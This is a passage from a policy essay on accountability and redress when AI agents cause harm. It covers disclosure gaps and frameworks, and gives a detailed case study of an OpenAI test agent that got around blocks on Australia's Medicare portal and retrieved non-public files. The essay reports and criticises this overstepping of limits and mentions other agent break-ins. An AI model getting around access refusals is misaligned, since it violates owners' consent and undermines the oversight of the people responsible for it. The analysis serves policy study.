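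The counts need more caution. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that gave enough detail about how an agent operates, so the sample is not representative. Every document also had to describe at least one mechanism connecting a model to the outside world, which helps explain why tools were so prominent. One person did most of the coding, and no second coder independently checked it. A company may also have a good complaints process that it describes elsewhere or keeps private.

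A further problem is that most of the documents are research papers. A paper about how well an agent edits code involves no customers to compensate, so there is little reason for it to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other documents show the same pattern, though the group is small. Eleven were clear about tools and nine about traces, but only one each about checkpoints, independent validation and contestation, and none about recovery. The audit is good evidence that people who write about AI agents pay more attention to action than to repair. It provides little evidence about how well companies treat people like Ben, and it includes only three governance frameworks, too few to rank.

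### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index gives a better picture of commercial products. For its latest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet. They used public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The figures describe the position on 31 December 2025:

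- Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. With 30 agents, this makes 240 entries, and 135 of them were empty.
- For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results. For 23, there was no information about testing by third parties.
- Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others had no documented way to stop them, even though they act autonomously.
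- Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions.
- For 21 agents, the developers documented no default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI.

The AI Agent Index classes thirteen of the agents it covers as operating at frontier levels of autonomy. According to its website, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these. Testing the underlying model is not a substitute, because the same model is much more dangerous when it has access to a payment account.

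The Index also suggests that adopting a framework is easier than showing that an agent is safe. Half of the agents had a published safety or trust framework, and all but five had a documented compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or an information-security standard. Yet business agents were missing the largest share of safety information, 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues note that business platforms tend to define safety as compliance and data security. A buyer could therefore see several certificates without learning how often the agent makes errors such as changing the wrong person's record.

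Missing public information doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figures are also almost a year old, and some of these products have changed a great deal since. Governments have begun to encourage outside testing. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Singapore announced a testing guide for AI agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms. Accreditation would make it easier to trust a test, but only if a developer commissions one and publishes the results.

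### Why the frameworks leave these gaps

The frameworks have these gaps partly because the OECD, NIST and ISO wrote their texts, and the EU negotiated most of its Act, before companies sold AI agents widely. They mainly had in mind a model that produces an output or helps somebody make a decision, such as whether to lend to an applicant. The applicant usually knows that she applied, and the bank knows whom it rejected, so the bank has an obvious point at which to offer an explanation or an appeal. An agent may instead harm a stranger in the fifteenth of 40 steps, on another company's website, while completing the task its user wanted.

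The EU Act's categories reflect this older view. Its high-risk category depends largely on a system's intended use and much less on what the system can access, such as other people's tickets.

But age can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore's framework is new, covers agents and still has no main heading for redress. IMDA wrote it for organisations that want to deploy agents, and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. Such organisations naturally ask how to control the risks of their own systems. Under the framework's section on "end-user responsibility", they should tell users what an agent can do and train employees to oversee it. Ben is neither a user nor an employee. A company following the framework would treat him as a risk to manage, and could record in its risk register how likely he is to lose his seat without deciding what he is owed if he does.

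Ben also has little standing, the right to bring a complaint or claim that somebody must consider. A voluntary framework can't give him legal rights. The EU Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation in certain cases. But the regulator uses complaints to help it supervise companies and does not have to decide whether Ben should get his $750.

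The way companies build agents makes these gaps worse. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will use the agents for, and the customers can't inspect how the model works. Each company could follow a framework for its own part and assume that one of the others would deal with complaints. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page concludes that no single organisation clearly bears responsibility. Many product descriptions leave responsibility similarly unclear, but a court can still find one or more of the companies liable in contract or negligence.

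Tibebu and Shemtaga argue, more radically, that all these frameworks assume good design can make people meaningfully accountable, and that none gives a test for when this is possible. They offer their Accountability Horizon as that test. The weaknesses in their theorem make it a poor reason to abandon the frameworks.

### Can courts and regulators do the rest?

Defenders can reply that this criticism misunderstands the frameworks' purpose. A building code specifies where fire exits must go, and nobody objects that it doesn't compensate tenants after a fire, because courts and insurers handle that. Similarly, an AI framework should help organisations prevent harm, and ordinary law should deal with harm that still occurs.

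Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework for AI agents in January 2026. She said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors, but that consumer protection laws applied however a company provided its service, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. The EU AI Act likewise leaves people's existing rights to compensation in place.

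This reply is largely right about money. NIST and ISO cannot order anyone to pay Ben, and it would be strange to expect a management standard to replace a court. Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada under ordinary legal rules, without relying on any AI framework. A framework can even help a claimant by giving the court some idea of what a careful company does. If a supplier let its agent cancel non-refundable tickets without anyone's approval, Ben's lawyer could point out that IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible acts. Frameworks can also help defendants. A Texas statute that took effect in January 2026 gives some companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI a defence against the state's attorney general.

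The reply works much less well for the other parts of repair. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but it can't recreate a log that nobody kept or give Ben a seat on a flight that left a year ago. If nobody tells him that an AI agent cancelled his ticket, he may never find out whom to sue. Before the agent starts work, somebody has to arrange for notice, a reference number and a way to reverse what it does. Organisations use frameworks for exactly this kind of preparation.

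Ordinary law also has gaps, such as the one that may leave Ben with no claim against the supplier. Leaving compensation to the courts isn't enough if the courts will not provide it either. Legislators would have to change the law, or companies would have to promise more than it requires.

Singapore may be the country most likely to connect general principles to the individual acts of AI agents. In October 2026 its government said that existing guidelines applied to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Two systems under development would connect principles to acts. The financial regulator is working with banks and AI companies on one that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep a record for auditors. The government's technology agency is building the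 other, an internal register of public bodies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

In November a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a registry where anyone dealing with an agent could verify its identity and mandate. The minister Jasmin Lau replied that confidence in agents depended on three questions: who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). With good answers to her questions, Ben would know whom to complain to and whether the agent had any right to cancel his ticket, but not how to get his seat back. The government should therefore add a fourth question about how a person harmed by an agent can have the harm put right.

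## One case from start to finish: the OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal

In 2026 Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, was in much the same position as Ben. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance scheme and manages data on more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). In June an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into the agency's portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved files not meant for the public. The agency didn't notice, and OpenAI took nearly three months to tell it.

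The most detailed evidence is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them through parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on them. The messages show the government's delays almost hour by hour but much less about what happened inside OpenAI.

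### From the entry to the announcement

As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried the Medicare portal, which blocked some of its requests, and found a way around the blocks.

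| Date | What happened | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency informs the national cyber security centre | 88 |
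| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the Prime Minister's office heard about the entry. It found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the attack that METR investigated.

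Services Australia and the rest of the government account for the other nine days. The agency has security analysts on duty around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. Gallagher admitted that they could manage the inbox better and said it attracts hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

### Where the accounts conflict

Many reports date the entry to 18 June and count 84 days to OpenAI's email. The entry happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Using one time zone for both events gives 83 days. Infobae reports that OpenAI detected the problem on 11 August, which fits with a written record by the 12th.

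The disagreement about other websites is more serious. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describes the agent's contact with three other public bodies as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the health institute. Another was the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, where Infobae reports that the state's premier, Chris Minns, said an agent had accessed a research database. Marles and Minns could both be right if the database was open to the public. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

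Albanese also said that the agent had written files to a government server, a claim that Tom's Hardware described as still under investigation. OpenAI had already told Services Australia in its first email that the agent had created a small test file. The company's public statement in September, as quoted in news reports, mentioned only the information the agent had accessed.

No published evidence contradicts OpenAI's finding that the agent did not access patient records, and the government also believes it did not. But the finding comes from OpenAI's own review, and OpenAI said only that it had found no evidence of access.

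### Authorisation: the task, the access and the owner's consent

OpenAI was entitled to set the task. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*, Marles called the task harmless, and researchers regularly use the portal to look up such figures. A research assistant given the same instruction could reasonably have understood it to allow searching public websites and asking for data, but not getting around a refusal. OpenAI couldn't have authorised that, because the files belonged to somebody else.

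The agent could reach the internal files because OpenAI had connected it to the internet and the portal had a weakness. The weakness gave the agent permission but not authorisation. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites would probably not have helped, because the Medicare portal is an obvious source of Medicare statistics and would likely have been on the list. OpenAI also needed to monitor what the agent did on the portal.

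Services Australia had consented to people reading its public statistics, and the portal's blocks showed that this consent did not cover the other files. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, customers wanted an AI agent to use their own accounts, so there was a real dispute about whose consent mattered. The Medicare case involved no such customer. OpenAI had built and deployed the agent and given it the task, and nobody had authorised the entry.

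In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that tests should examine how agents complete their tasks as well as whether they do. This case supports her argument, because an agent that breaks into a server to find the right figure would get full marks on a test that scores only the final answer.

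### Answerability: the October hearing

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney. He began by apologising: "We should have handled our responsibilities better" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have told the people affected much sooner. He also agreed that the entry "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

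Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. This is a weak reason for waiting 29 days, because Services Australia needed only the name of the website and the time of the entry to start checking its own logs. Kwon conceded that it is better to give notice with partial information. Dave Orr of Anthropic, a rival whose agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, told the hearing that his company would have notified the government within days.

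On 16 September, OpenAI had another chance to mention the incident when it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. The framework came with six examples, but the Medicare case was not among them. Under the framework, incidents that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It makes sense not to publicise a weakness before the owner has fixed it, but this doesn't justify waiting to tell the owner privately.

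The hearing met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. OpenAI gave an account, members of parliament questioned it, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The company also faced possible consequences, including stricter laws. But the committee had little power to compel answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and an Australian committee can't realistically enforce a summons against someone in California.

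Other forums had different limits:

- **Parliament** can order the government to produce documents, as The Point (2025) explains. This power gives it access to the government's emails, but not to records that only OpenAI holds.
- **The AI Safety Institute** monitors and tests AI systems and advises regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. This is an advisory role, and Johnson said in September that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.
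- **The government's taskforce** could demand explanations from public agencies. For OpenAI's side it depended at least partly on technical information that the company agreed to supply.
- **The police** can obtain search warrants, but they never opened an investigation.

OpenAI therefore answered largely by choice, and it had good reason to, since AI companies want public support for building data centres and research labs in Australia. Bovens accepts an informal obligation of this kind, and here it led OpenAI to make a real admission. Such an obligation would have much less effect on a company with no plans in the country, or on an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's.

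Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Because of this, he said, the company told the New South Wales government about another unauthorised entry within 48 hours. If accurate, that is a great improvement on 83 days, but the figure is OpenAI's own. The alarm matters as much as prompt reporting, because if OpenAI had found the Medicare incident on 12 August and sent its email within 48 hours, the agency would still have been unaware of the entry for about eight weeks.

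### Repair: what changed and who was owed anything

Services Australia began repairing the portal's security while it was still investigating. The portal was an old system, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected site. These steps protect the data in future but don't recover what the agent copied. The government could ask OpenAI to delete any copies and confirm the deletion in writing.

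OpenAI's repairs go well beyond this portal. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The company uses its own AI models to help with the review, so people need to check the models' findings, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

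On the known facts, OpenAI owed patients no compensation, because the agent didn't take their records or interrupt their care. The government did suffer a loss, because its staff spent weeks investigating. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which its newsroom compiled from other reports with the help of AI, OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. If so, Australian taxpayers will bear the cost of the investigation. In his apology, Kwon acknowledged the wrong and promised change, but he apparently didn't offer to pay for the investigation.

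### Why the police did not investigate

When Albanese announced the incident, he said there would "obviously be legal consequences" and that the government was seeking urgent advice on whether to refer it to the police. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have reported it.

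HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law. The lack of an investigation doesn't show this, because the police never examined the question. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. But the basic federal offence requires a person who intends to access restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the entry before August.

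Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, argues that AI companies should face the same legal consequences as a company whose employee commits an offence. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI chose to have software do work that an employee might have done. But a company's criminal responsibility normally depends on what its employees, officers or legal agents did, and courts would probably not count software as any of these. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that people at OpenAI were at fault in how they prepared or supervised the test. OpenAI might have a good defence if it took sensible precautions, but nobody outside the company has established whether it did.

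### The rapid review and the proposed laws

On 10 November Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, but it had not yet released the full report. "Accepted" can be misleading, because some of the recommendations only ask the government to consider something.

| Measure | What the government has accepted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
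| Safety standards for AI developers | They will be mandatory | The exact duties |
| AI safety regulator | It will be able to impose penalties and evaluate models independently | How it will carry out evaluations |
| Reporting of incidents within a time limit | The review asked the government to consider this, and Albanese says the national standards will require notification | The deadline, and what counts as an incident |
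| Offence of failing to prevent harm | Government departments will work with the police on options | Whether to create the offence |
| Government agencies' own security | Staff will get clearer rules for passing on reports, and agencies will disconnect or isolate systems that needn't be online | How quickly agencies will do this |

None of the proposed duties on AI companies had become law by the start of December. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had already announced the plan for the standards in July, in *AI in Australia's interests*. In September Andrew Charlton, the minister responsible for the digital economy, said the government wanted to introduce bills by the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. Information Age reported on 1 December that the government would introduce legislation in 2027, which suggests a delay.

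UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying The Guardian, lists six duties the government will consider. Companies would have to maintain safety controls, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to changes in the rules. These duties would fill much of the gap in answerability, since OpenAI could no longer choose whether to give notice. But none would require a company to compensate anyone, so if an agent did steal patients' records, the patients would still have to rely on other law.

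If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks for incidents will have none to report. OpenAI would have met such a deadline by emailing promptly in August, almost eight weeks after the entry. The rule must therefore also require companies to monitor their agents. HeadTopics reports that companies which report on time should receive some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because otherwise the companies that search hardest for incidents would risk the most punishment.

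The proposed offence would apply to a developer whose model did something harmful if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Australia has used a similar approach to foreign bribery since 2024, when it made companies criminally liable for bribes by their associates unless they had adequate procedures to prevent them. The offence would address the difficulty with Santow's comparison because courts would examine the company's own precautions. Its effect would depend on what they accept as reasonable steps for a technology that changes every few months, so the new standards would have to be specific enough to guide courts.

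### What existing rules for people would have caught

Under ordinary rules, a researcher who got around a refusal as the agent did, knowing she had no right to the files, could have been prosecuted. Most researchers would not have tried, partly because they could lose their jobs. The agent had no job to lose, so OpenAI had to restrain it through training, technical limits and supervision.

Supervision might also have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the incident. A manager who received unpublished government figures from an assistant would probably ask where they came from. But nobody can read billions of test runs, so an automatic alarm is needed instead.

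Existing law would have done little to shorten the 29 days that OpenAI then waited. Australian privacy law requires many organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold. The files apparently contained no personal information, and the duty falls on the organisation holding the data, not on the intruder. Security researchers customarily tell owners about weaknesses they find, but they face no general legal deadline for doing so. A duty on AI companies to notify the owner would therefore be new.

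The government could have shortened its nine-day internal delay without a new law. Services Australia could have forwarded the inbox to the analysts already working through the night, with instructions to call the national cyber security centre about any credible report of an intrusion.
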